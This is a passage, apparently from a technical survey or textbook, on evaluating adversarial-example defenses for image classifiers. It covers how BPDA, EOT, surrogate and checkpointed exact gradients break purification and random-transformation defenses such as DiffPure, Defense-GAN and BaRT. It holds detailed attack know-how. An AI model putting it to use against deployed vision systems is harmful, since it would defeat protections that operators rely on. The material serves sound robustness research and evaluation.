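Athalye and colleagues matched their attack to each of the five transformations of Guo and colleagues. For JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, it was enough to treat the transformation as the identity when computing the gradient. For random crops, they averaged the gradient over many random draws (EOT), and for total-variation minimisation and quilting, they combined EOT with BPDA. The strongest of the defenses fell to 0% accuracy at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, and every targeted attack succeeded. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that the defense may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full information about the quilting process.

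Athalye and Carlini also used BPDA to break Pixel Deflection, which randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. The attack lowered the defense's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% at ε = 4/255. The targeted version succeeded 97% of the time, even though they counted a success only if the system gave the chosen label in nine runs out of ten.

BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% by skipping the long chain of pixel-by-pixel steps in which gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues also tested PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the setup that had given its best published result, and found the combination no more robust than the classifier alone.

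Defense-GAN resisted attack better. Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, adjusting the short list of numbers z instead of the pixels. They found pictures G(z) that were close to a real digit but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these pictures unchanged, since the generator can already produce them, and would have 0% accuracy. But the real defense searches for z by gradient descent and doesn't find it exactly, and this error was enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST. The remaining protection therefore came from the imprecision of the search, not from the principle behind the defense.

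### Is the identity a good stand-in?

The usual argument for the identity, which Athalye and colleagues also give, is that designers build a reconstruction so that t(x) ≈ x. If the output is close to the input, the derivative should be close to that of the identity. This does not follow. Take a single pixel between 0 and 1, and let

t(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

A reconstruction can stay close to its input without having a useful derivative. Suppose it maps each pixel x, on a 0–1 scale, to x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The output is never more than 0.01 from the input, which is under three levels on the 0–255 scale. But the slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative for about 47% of inputs. At those inputs, an attacker who followed the true derivative would push the pixel the wrong way. Rounding also keeps the output near the input, but its slope is zero.

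Closeness does limit the average slope over a distance. If t(x) is always within c of x, the average slope between x and x + d differs from 1 by at most 2c/d. With c = 0.01, the average slope across the full width of an 8/255 budget (d = 16/255) is between 0.68 and 1.32. Over one PGD step of 2/255, it could be anything from −1.55 to 3.55. The identity is therefore a better guide than the exact derivative for this t, because its slope is about right at the scale of the whole attack, even though it is badly wrong at any given point.

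The same reasoning extends to whole images if the classifier is linear. Let S be the sum of the magnitudes of its weights. An attack that ignores the reconstruction shifts the score by εS. If the reconstruction changes each pixel by at most c, on both the clean and the attacked image, it can cancel at most 2cS of that shift, leaving at least (ε − 2c)S. In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs and weights averaging 0.01, an attack with ε = 8/255 shifts the score by 0.96, and a reconstruction with c = 0.01 can't reduce that below 0.35. To cancel the attack completely, a reconstruction must be able to change pixels by at least half the attacker's budget, and then it no longer satisfies t(x) ≈ x closely enough for the argument.

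At ε = 8/255, this guarantee covers neither PixelDefend, which may move a pixel by 16/255, nor rounding to eight levels, which may move it by 18/255. BPDA defeated both anyway, so the reconstruction's closeness to the input can't be the whole explanation. The stand-in's gradient is useful if following it raises the true loss. To first order, a small move v in the input changes the loss by gᵀJv. A move along g therefore helps the attacker whenever gᵀJg is positive, which can happen even when J is nothing like the identity.

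Averaging and projection have this property. If t replaces an image by the nearest point in some flat subspace, then J is symmetric and J² = J, so gᵀJg equals the squared length of Jg, which is never negative. The identity can then be inefficient, because some of g points in directions that t erases, but a small step along g will not lower the loss. A reconstruction that moves an image to the nearest point of a smooth surface of natural images behaves in roughly the same way close to the surface. (PGD uses only the signs of g, so this is a guide and not a guarantee.)

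The crude blur from the three-pixel example is a projection. An attacker who uses BPDA with the identity in place of the blur's gradient finds the same perturbation as the grey-box attacker, which lowers the score but leaves the label as "cat". The best perturbation lowers the score twice as much and changes the label, so a defender who tested the blur only with BPDA would have wrongly counted this picture as robust.

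In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim re-tested DISCO, a reconstruction defense that does not use a diffusion model. Under a BPDA attack, DISCO kept 47.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Because DISCO is differentiable, they could also backpropagate through it directly, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

A reconstruction can also be very sensitive to small changes in its input. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a masked autoencoder, which divides a picture into patches, hides some of them and fills the gaps using the visible ones. They gave it a clean picture and an adversarial version that looked almost identical, and it produced clearly different reconstructions. It filled gaps in the clean picture mainly from similar patches, but in the attacked one it relied on distant and dissimilar patches. They use this sensitivity for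 defense by adjusting the input until the attention pattern settles. But the sensitivity also means that the Jacobian is very large in some directions, which an attacker can find by computing the exact gradient but not by approximating the Jacobian with the identity.

Diffusion purifiers are the most important case in which the identity approximation fails. Lee and Kim found that BPDA left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy, far more than stronger attacks did. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on maps of how several defenses change a clean picture. Blurring filters and JPEG return something close to the input, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even when there is nothing to remove. They conclude that the identity doesn't match what the purifier does.

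That is plausible, but the maps show the purifier's outputs, not its derivatives. A defense that added the same strong pattern to every picture would change its inputs a great deal, yet its Jacobian would still be exactly the identity. The maps do establish that an attacker facing a diffusion purifier can't rely on closeness between input and output to justify the identity approximation. The drop in accuracy when attackers use gradients from the purifier itself is better evidence against that approximation.

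### Gradients through hundreds of steps

A diffusion purifier is differentiable, since each of its steps is a neural network followed by some arithmetic, but computing the gradient through many steps can take too much memory. Backpropagation normally stores every layer's intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Each denoising step runs the whole network again, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested the energy-based walk on a single CIFAR-10 image, and standard backpropagation ran out of graphics processor memory beyond 150 of the 1,500 steps.

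Nie and colleagues, who designed DiffPure, used the adjoint method to compute the gradient with little memory. They treated denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation, instead of a series of separate steps. The attacker solves a second equation that runs from the purified image back to the input and yields the gradient. Solving it also recomputes the intermediate images, so the attacker doesn't have to store them. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

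Lee and Kim tested how much this matters. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. A version with only a few steps, which they call a surrogate process, fits in memory, so the attacker can backpropagate through it directly and use the resulting gradient against the full defense. Under PGD with EOT at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 74.38% accuracy against adjoint gradients and 46.84% against surrogate gradients. GDMP, a purifier that guides its denoising with the attacked image, had 75.59% accuracy against BPDA and 24.06% against surrogate gradients.

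The adjoint method also gave a misleading result for SODEF, a defense without a diffusion model. The classifier alone had 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With SODEF, accuracy was 57.76% under an attack with adjoint gradients, an apparent gain of about four points. Lee and Kim backpropagated through SODEF exactly and got 49.28%, so the defense had lowered the classifier's accuracy by about four points.

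They also found AutoAttack weaker than plain PGD with EOT. With surrogate gradients for both attacks, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. They recommended using PGD with EOT and backpropagating through the full defense if memory allows, or otherwise using a surrogate rather than the adjoint method. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) later followed this guideline in its tests. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* also attacks through a surrogate, with five denoising steps, and leaves out AutoAttack and BPDA, which earlier purifiers had already withstood.

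*DiffAttack* (2023) introduced two further ideas. The first saves memory by splitting the purification into segments and recomputing them one at a time during backpropagation. The second adds a deviated-reconstruction loss to the usual goal of raising the classifier's loss at the end. This added loss is meant to push the images at intermediate steps off course, which gives the attacker a useful signal long before the final output. It worked better when applied at steps spread evenly over the process than at the first or last steps alone.

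DiffBreak, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, uses EOT and a surrogate. According to Wang and colleagues, it limits the perturbation by LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two pictures look to people, but doesn't limit the change to any single pixel. Its success rates therefore can't be compared directly with results at ε = 8/255.

Gradient checkpointing removes the need for any approximation. On the forward pass, the attacker saves only the image at each step and the random noise used in that step. On the backward pass, the attacker starts from the last saved image, reruns one step with the same noise, computes the gradient through it, and keeps only the resulting gradient. The attacker then repeats this for each earlier step, back to the input. For a walk of 1,500 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, the saved images take only about 18 megabytes of memory, and the noise takes about the same amount.

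Reusing the same noise gives the exact gradient of the walk that took place, whereas fresh noise would give the gradient of a different walk. Du and colleagues compared this gradient with the one from ordinary backpropagation where both were feasible, and the two agreed to within about one part in a million. The method takes longer because rerunning each step roughly doubles the computation.

### What exact gradients found

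Du and colleagues used checkpointed gradients to attack three purifiers in front of the same CIFAR-10 classifier. They attacked 510 randomly chosen images for 100 steps at ε = 8/255 and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. The exact-gradient figures below come from APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adapts its step size. Ordinary PGD gave nearly the same results, such as 41.76% for DiffPure.

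| Defense | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA with EOT | Under exact gradients with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 42.75% |
| Purifier with a discrete diffusion model | 92.94% | 76.47% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based walk, smooth version | 85.69% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

Nie and colleagues had reported 70.64% for DiffPure with adjoint gradients. Sampling error on 510 images is about two percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the 28-point difference. The new figure puts DiffPure at about the level of the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. DiffPure classifies more clean images correctly than that network, but it is no longer more robust than the methods that retrain the classifier.

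Du and colleagues also re-tested the approximations in their own pipeline. The adjoint attack was very weak, leaving 91.67% accuracy on 100 images. A surrogate attack left 50.59% on the 510 images, 8 points more than the exact gradient, but still caused most of the accuracy loss. Later purifiers tested only with surrogates may therefore be somewhat weaker than reported. The exact attack took 18 minutes per image, the adjoint attack 23 and the surrogate attack 4. The adjoint method was therefore both slower and less accurate than the exact gradient, while the surrogate is still a reasonable choice for a quick test.

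On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255 and 50 attack steps, Du and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 22% accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier and 34% with a larger one, WideResNet-50-2. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% and 44.39%. Du and colleagues tested only 100 images, so each of their figures has a sampling error of four to five percentage points. There is little doubt that accuracy with ResNet-50 is lower than first reported, but more doubt about WideResNet-50-2.

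The energy-based defense suffered the largest fall, and one of its designers, Hill, is also an author of the attack. But the 6.08% needs a qualification. Differentiating the Langevin update gives the Jacobian of a single step:

J = I − (τ²/2) · H(x)

where I is the identity and H contains the second derivatives of the energy U. The original network uses leaky ReLU activations, which consist of two straight lines joined at a corner. Its energy is therefore made of flat pieces, H is zero almost everywhere, and J is exactly the identity.

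So for the original defense, BPDA with the identity already gave the exact gradient. The 54.9% that Hill and colleagues reported did not come from a poor approximation of the derivative, and checkpointing alone would not have lowered it. The problem is the same as with rounding, because the energy surface bends only at its corners, where the derivative does not capture the bending, and a walk of 1,500 steps crosses many corners.

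Du and colleagues therefore trained a new energy-based model of the same design with a smooth activation, which replaces each corner with a short curve. Its clean accuracy was about the same as the original's, and its accuracy under BPDA was slightly lower. Exact gradients through the smooth model contained the missing information, and an attack using them reduced its accuracy to 6.08%. That result applies only to the retrained model. The original kept 53.5% in their BPDA re-test, but nothing suggests that its corners offer real protection. An attacker could use the smooth model as a BPDA stand-in for the original, which would probably give a much better gradient direction than the identity does.

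### How many runs make a fair test?

A purifier that uses random noise can give different labels for the same picture, so an attack's measured success rate depends on how the tester defines success. Suppose the system labels a certain picture correctly in 95% of single runs, and a tester runs the defense once after every attack step and records a success at the first wrong answer. Even if the attack did nothing, the tester would have a 64% chance of recording a success within 20 steps. If the system averages the logits of 50 replicates, it will almost always label the same picture correctly.

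To avoid this, Du and colleagues saved the adversarial images and ran fresh replicates on them after the attack, which takes little compute because it requires no gradients. For the energy-based defense, checking an image took 27 seconds, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. They found that 50 replicates were enough on CIFAR-10, fewer than the 150 or so that Hill and colleagues had used.

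DiffAttack looked weaker when it was evaluated differently. The original report gave DiffPure an accuracy of only 46.88% under the attack. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and checked the saved images, accuracy was 55.49% with one fresh replicate and 61.57% with 50. Averaging explains only the last six points, since the first rise appeared with a single replicate. Counting the attack as successful at the first wrong answer may explain some of that first rise, as may differences in the test images.

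Using more replicates can help either the attacker or the defender, because averaging favours the result that most runs give. When Du and colleagues went from one replicate to 50 with their own attack, DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from 45.69% to 42.75%, while its clean accuracy rose from 89.00% to 93.33%. Their perturbations had made most runs on the affected images go wrong, so averaging removed the occasional correct prediction. DiffAttack's weaker perturbations had often made only a minority of runs go wrong, and averaging overrode those errors.

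A single replicate also makes small tests unreliable. In three trials on the same 60 images, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one replicate. With 50 replicates, it ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%. But an operator can rely on the averaged figure only if the deployed system also averages. If it purifies each picture only once to save time, an occasional wrong answer becomes the system's output, and an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly needs only one wrong answer.

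## How do random transformations try to break a perturbation?

A random transformation defense changes the whole picture, for example by shifting it a few pixels, rotating it or altering its colours. It leaves the perturbation in place, whereas a reconstruction tries to restore the picture as it was before the attack. A good classifier will usually still recognise a cat after a small shift, but the perturbation may lose its effect because the attacker chose the change to each pixel to suit the classifier's sensitivity at that exact position.

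In the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, a perturbation of 8/255 that matches the sign of every weight shifts the score by 0.96. Suppose the defense moves the picture one pixel to the right, so that each change falls on the neighbouring weight. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, about half of the changes now work against the attack, and the typical shift is only 0.02. Moving the picture weakens the perturbation less in real networks, because neighbouring weights are often similar and convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over the picture.

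An attacker who knew the transformation in advance could design a perturbation that still works after it is applied. The defense therefore draws a new transformation at random for each input, after the attacker has chosen the perturbation.

### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds two random steps before ImageNet classifiers. The first enlarges a 299 × 299 picture to a random size of up to 330 × 330. The second places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. A picture of the smallest size has 33 × 33 possible positions and one of the largest size has 2 × 2, so there are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

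They tested the defense on 5,000 photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly, so clean accuracy without the defense was 100%. With it, clean accuracy was between 97.3% and 99.3%, without any retraining. They then considered three attackers: one that ignored the random steps, one that attacked through a single fixed pattern with the picture in the centre, and one that attacked through 21 patterns at once. The table shows the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3. The last column comes from a subset of 500 images.

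| Attack | No defense | Attacker ignores the defense | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, ε = 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

DeepFool, like Carlini and Wagner's attack, takes many steps to find a small change that flips the label. Xie and colleagues argued that such attacks overfit to the network they target, while the cruder one-step attack transfers better. To test how small a shift could break an attack, they allowed only four image positions, one pixel apart, and let the attacker use three of them. On the fourth, Inception-v3 classified 70.2% of images correctly under Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 0.8% on the three the attacker had used. Under the one-step attack, accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 38.8%.

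But the high scores are partly due to the choice of attacks. An attack such as DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance may bring it back. Randomly adjusting the brightness, which moves no pixels, raised accuracy under DeepFool from 0% to 79.4%. It had almost no effect against the one-step attack (33.2%, compared with 33.0%). PGD, which uses the whole perturbation budget, would have been a harder test.

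Xie and colleagues thought it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 patterns at once, and presented an attack on 21 of them as very strong. But as the last column of the table shows, attacking just those 21 was enough to lower accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack by more than 30 points and to remove the defense's entire benefit against the one-step attack.

### Second place against attackers without access

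The defense came second in the 2017 Google Brain competition, behind the entry based on HGD. Under the rules described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), each attacking team submitted a program that received a picture and a budget of between 4/255 and 16/255, and returned an altered picture. The program could not query the defenses, and the attackers didn't know which classifier they would face or how the defense would process the picture before classifying it.

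The second-placed entry used a publicly available, adversarially trained network as its classifier. The team that won both attack tracks included the same network among the eight it used to build its untargeted attack, but the attackers did not know about the entry's random steps. The entry also mirrored the picture half the time and averaged the predictions from 30 random patterns.

The entry classified 92.4% of the attacked pictures correctly, averaged over all attacks, while the same network without the additions scored 77.3% and came 56th. Part of this 15-point gain may come from averaging and mirroring. Against the attack it handled worst, the entry's accuracy was only 25.2%. This was still far above the unprotected network's 1.9%, but another entry, which came 24th overall, never fell below 53.6%.

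### Barrage of Random Transforms

If attackers can prepare for 21 patterns, defenders can respond by making the set of possible transformations much larger and more varied. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines 25 transformations into a defense called BaRT. BaRT's developers report in NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* that they could defeat every transformation with 100% reliability when it was used alone.

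The transformations fall into ten groups: reduced colour precision, JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, changes to the picture's frequencies, zooming, colour shifts, contrast changes, conversion to grey, and denoising. For each picture, BaRT picks several groups at random, takes one transformation from each, and applies them in random order and at random strength. JPEG quality, for instance, varies between 55 and 95. The designers set these ranges by eye on ten training pictures so that they could still reliably tell what each picture showed.

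There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways to choose five of ten groups when order matters, and 3,628,800 ways to order all ten, before counting the choices within a group or the strengths. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the general formula n!/(n − k)! for choosing k of n groups, and argues that the number of possibilities makes it very hard for an attacker to prepare.

However, the number of draws is a poor guide to the attacker's difficulty, because a large set helps the defense only if the gradients point in different directions. Some draws are duplicates, since zooming in and then converting to grey gives essentially the same picture as converting first. More importantly, different pictures can have the same attack gradient. Adding a random amount of brightness to every pixel gives endlessly many different pictures, but for a linear classifier the gradient is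 identical for all of them, so one perturbation works against every draw. Conversely, two transformations can be enough to create a conflict, as the blur did in the three-pixel example.

The BaRT paper tested whether different random draws call for different perturbations by comparing the gradients at consecutive steps of PGD. It used the absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.28 without transformations and 0.016 with ten, and the paper concluded that no single perturbation suited all the draws. The low similarity could instead come from noise, because the attacker estimated each gradient from only 40 random draws, and two noisy estimates of the same gradient can be almost perpendicular.

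The main results are for ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the classifier's five best guesses.

| Network | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
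| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

Raff and colleagues described this as an improvement of up to 24 times over earlier work (36% divided by 1.5%). The ratio is so large mainly because the comparison network, trained to withstand the one-step attack, was weak against PGD.

BaRT's original evaluation was more demanding than most at the time. Its designers attacked it using PGD with both EOT and BPDA, and trained small networks to imitate the transformations that lack a useful gradient. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) later found these imitations inadequate and the published robustness too optimistic. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also notes that the original evaluation included no black-box attacks, which could have revealed gradient masking.

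The developers also argued that attacking BaRT takes a great deal of computing. Attackers who wanted BaRT to give a particular wrong label never succeeded against ten transformations, and running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of NVIDIA's DGX machines. NVIDIA compares this to cryptography, where the aim is to make an attack require too much computing to attempt. But that year covers a whole set of experiments, so it doesn't show how much computing it takes to fool the system once, or how much a more efficient attack would need.

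### Combining the predictions

As with the energy-based walk, one unlucky draw can give the wrong label, so most of these defenses classify several transformed copies and combine the results. Sitawarin and colleagues write the ideal version as

g(x) = E[ softmax f(t(x; θ)) ]

where θ stands for everything random about the transformation. In their design, it covers which transformations the system uses, in what order, whether it skips any of them, and how strongly it applies the rest. The softmax turns the classifier's logits into probabilities, and E is the average over all possible draws. The system can't compute this average exactly, so it makes n independent draws:

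gₙ(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ softmax f(t(x; θᵢ))

and answers with the class that has the highest average probability. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the average is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.16 for ten draws and 0.09 for thirty.

The alternative to averaging the probabilities is a majority vote, which counts only the top class predicted for each copy. The two rules can disagree. If the probabilities of "cat" for three copies of a picture are 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, and "dog" is the only other class, the average is 0.62 and the answer is "cat". The vote is two to one for "dog". Most earlier defenses used the vote, but Sitawarin and colleagues got better results from averaging, which accounts for the confidence of each prediction.

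Averaging also makes the system less random. As n grows, the average gₙ(x) approaches g(x), which depends only on the picture. An attacker then faces a fixed function again and doesn't need to predict individual random draws.

### Transformations without the randomness

Combining several views of a picture can help even when the attacker knows which views the system will use. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) averaged a classifier's outputs over the original picture, its mirror image and a few slightly shifted crops. They fixed the crops in advance and used the same ones for every picture.

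The linear classifier again suggests why this could work. Averaging the scores of a picture and its mirror image is the same as averaging each weight with the one at the mirrored position. If all the weights have the same magnitude but unrelated signs, half of these pairs cancel, and the largest shift an attacker can cause in the score falls from 0.96 to 0.48. The object's contribution to the score falls much less if the object looks similar in a mirror. A real classifier trained on mirrored pictures will already respond similarly to a picture and its mirror image, so averaging their scores helps less.

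The measured gains were modest. On seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by between 1.3 and 2.7 points, with almost no change in clean accuracy. For one of them, TRADES, mirroring alone accounted for 1.7 of the 2.4 points gained. A network without adversarial training gained more, from 16.2% to 29.8%, but it was tested at ε = 2/255 because at 8/255 it would have had almost no accuracy to measure.

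These small gains are more believable than BaRT's large ones. The transformations here are deterministic and differentiable, so the attacker has the exact gradient and AutoAttack is a suitable test. Pérez and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by raising the perturbation budget to 64/255. Accuracy fell to 0.01%, as it should if gradients aren't masked.

### What the transformations cost

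Every additional draw requires another pass through the classifier. The competition entry with 30 patterns needed a median of 126 seconds for 100 pictures, compared with 17 seconds for the same network alone. Applying the transformations also takes time, a few hundred milliseconds per picture when BaRT used several of them.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on whether the classifier has trained on the transformations. Resizing and padding lowered an unchanged classifier's accuracy by at most 2.7 points, but Xie and colleagues kept the range of sizes narrow because a wider one would have lowered it significantly. Clean accuracy fell further when Pérez and colleagues replaced mirroring and crops with blurring on TRADES, which had not trained on blurred pictures. It dropped from 84.9% to between 76.8% and 81.6%, depending on the filter, and robust accuracy dropped by 2.9 to 7.4 points. Crops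 also lowered both figures when they tested a version of the network that had trained without crops.

The usual remedy is to train the classifier on transformed pictures. Guo and colleagues did this, and BaRT later did the same, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on its transformed pictures. Even so, BaRT lowered top-1 clean accuracy by 11 points. Averaging over as many as 13 draws of five transformations each could recover this loss, but it did not improve top-1 accuracy under attack.

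Retraining may also undo some of the robustness. It removes the main attraction of a plug-in, because the operator has to adapt the classifier to the defense and probably repeat the work whenever either changes. An operator who can't retrain is largely limited to mild transformations that the classifier already tolerates, such as small shifts, resizing and mirroring.

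## Why does averaging over the randomness restore the attack?

A random defense approximates the averaged prediction g(x) = E[softmax f(t(x; θ))]. This average depends only on the picture x, so it has an ordinary gradient. An attacker who knows the distribution of the random draws θ can estimate that gradient without trying every draw.

### Estimating the gradient of an average

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Let h(x; θ) be something the attacker wants to raise, such as the classifier's loss on one transformed copy. Then

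∇ₓ E[h(x; θ)] = E[∇ₓ h(x; θ)]

provided that the chance of each draw doesn't depend on the picture. The attacker estimates the right-hand side by sampling, much as a pollster estimates a country's opinion from a few hundred people. Expectation over transformation (EOT) combines this estimate with PGD:

1. Draw n transformations from the distribution that the defense uses.
2. Apply each one to the current picture, run the classifier, and backpropagate to the untransformed picture. If a transformation has no useful derivative, use a BPDA stand-in.
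3. Average the n gradients, move each pixel one step in the direction of the sign, and project back into the budget.
4. Repeat with n new draws.

The attack computes n gradients at each step, one per draw, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step needs 2,000 forward and backward passes for each picture. The number of draws needed depends on how much the gradients differ from draw to draw, not on how many transformations are possible, just as a poll of a large country needs no more people than a poll of a small one.

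Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed EOT for a different purpose. Adversarial pictures often stopped working when printed and photographed from a new angle, so the researchers treated camera angle, lighting and noise as random transformations. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures under random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise, an ordinary classifier gave the attacker's chosen label on 96.4% of new random draws and the correct label on 0.9%. The researchers also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern on its shell, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

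A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, because the same perturbation has to work for all of them. Random transformations can therefore provide some real protection when the perturbation budget is fixed. But it is hard to tell whether an attack fails because of this protection or because the attacker's gradient is noisy.

### Average loss or loss of the average?

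The attacker also has to choose what to average. Three common choices are:

- the average loss: (1/n) · Σᵢ L(f(t(x; θᵢ)), y)
- the loss of the averaged probabilities: L((1/n) · Σᵢ softmax f(t(x; θᵢ)), y)
- the loss of the averaged logits: L((1/n) · Σᵢ f(t(x; θᵢ)), y)

The average loss over transformed copies differs from the loss of the averaged prediction because cross-entropy is not linear. If "cat" gets a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another, the average loss is 1.20, but the averaged probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69.

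The gradients also differ. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient on one copy is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The average loss therefore gives the second copy nine times the weight of the first, although the classifier already misclassifies the second and the attacker would gain more by working on the first. The loss of the averaged probabilities weights each copy by p(1 − p), which is the same for both. But this weight nearly vanishes when the classifier is very confident. If p on the first copy were 0.999, its weight would be about 90 times smaller than the second copy's. Averaging the logits gives every copy equal weight regardless of p.

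The original EOT attack averages the loss, while Hill et al. and Du et al. average the logits. Results reported under "PGD with EOT" may therefore come from attacks of different strength.

### How many draws are enough?

The error of a sampled average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Suppose a pixel's average gradient is 1, but individual draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the attack depends on how often the estimate has the right sign. The last column assumes a linear classifier whose pixels all behave this way.

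| Draws per step | Standard error | Right sign | Share of the largest possible shift, after one full-budget step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 58% | 16% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 66% | 31% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 84% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% | 95% |

An attacker can also average over time by taking many small steps. In the same example, with one draw per step and a step size of a quarter of the budget, the pixels keep moving back and forth, and the attack settles at about 47% of the largest possible shift. With a step size of a fortieth of the budget, it reaches 93%, but the noise slows it down, so it takes about 250 steps.

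Published tests disagree about how many draws suffice. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), which randomises the network itself, used ten and found no significant gain from more. Wang and colleagues found that going from one draw to five made their transfer attack much stronger, while going to ten added little and took much longer. But for the random defense in *DRIFT* (2025), 20 draws were still not enough at large budgets. At ε = 8/255, going from 5 draws to 20 lowered robust accuracy by about 19 points, with 6.3 of those points coming from the increase from 10 to 20. At ε = 1/255, going from 5 draws to 20 lowered it by only 5.8 points.

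Running the attack several times is a poor substitute for averaging the gradient over the defense's randomness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) advises testers to stabilise the gradient before running an iterative attack, which needs a stable gradient to succeed. Averaging the results of n failed attacks doesn't provide one.

Attackers who see only the system's outputs can average too. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), Square Attack with averaged queries succeeded almost 80% of the time against a defense that adds random noise to the input. But averaging removes only random error. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defense that distorts the outputs deterministically, so repeating a query gives the same distortion each time.

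### The break of random resizing and padding

The strongest attack that Xie and colleagues considered was built using 21 fixed patterns of size and position. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack overfits to those patterns and doesn't account for the other 12,507. They instead used EOT, which samples from the whole distribution of patterns.

In the original paper, Inception-v3 kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack, at a budget of 10/255. EOT reduced this to 0% at about 8/255, and every targeted attack succeeded. For both results, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the system misclassified the image in all ten runs. A single small perturbation therefore worked at nearly all sizes and positions, and the randomness provided no measurable protection against a white-box attacker.

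They also broke stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons inside the classifier. Its designers had tested it only against a single gradient step computed from one random draw. With ten draws per step and a fix for a numerical problem in the gradients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

Designers of random defenses often reply that EOT requires more computation. Athalye and colleagues reject this argument because a defense that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. *MOAT* (2026) still makes it. It uses random resizing to protect vision transformers from inputs designed to slow them down, and argues that EOT would make attacks require much more computation. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) is more careful, because it includes an EOT attack on its random augmentations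 and claims robustness only to transfer attacks.

### Re-testing BaRT

Raff and colleagues originally tested BaRT using small neural networks as BPDA stand-ins for its transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT with advice from its designers and tested how good those stand-ins were.

They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and applied ten transformations to each picture. Every attack was PGD with EOT, run for 40 steps at ε = 16/255, and only the gradients differed. They also tested a version of BaRT without the non-differentiable transformations.

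| Gradients used in the attack | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable BaRT |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Learned BPDA stand-ins | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where available, learned BPDA elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact for every transformation | – | 26.06% |

The learned stand-ins made a worse attack than the identity, which ignores what the transformations do. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four possible reasons:

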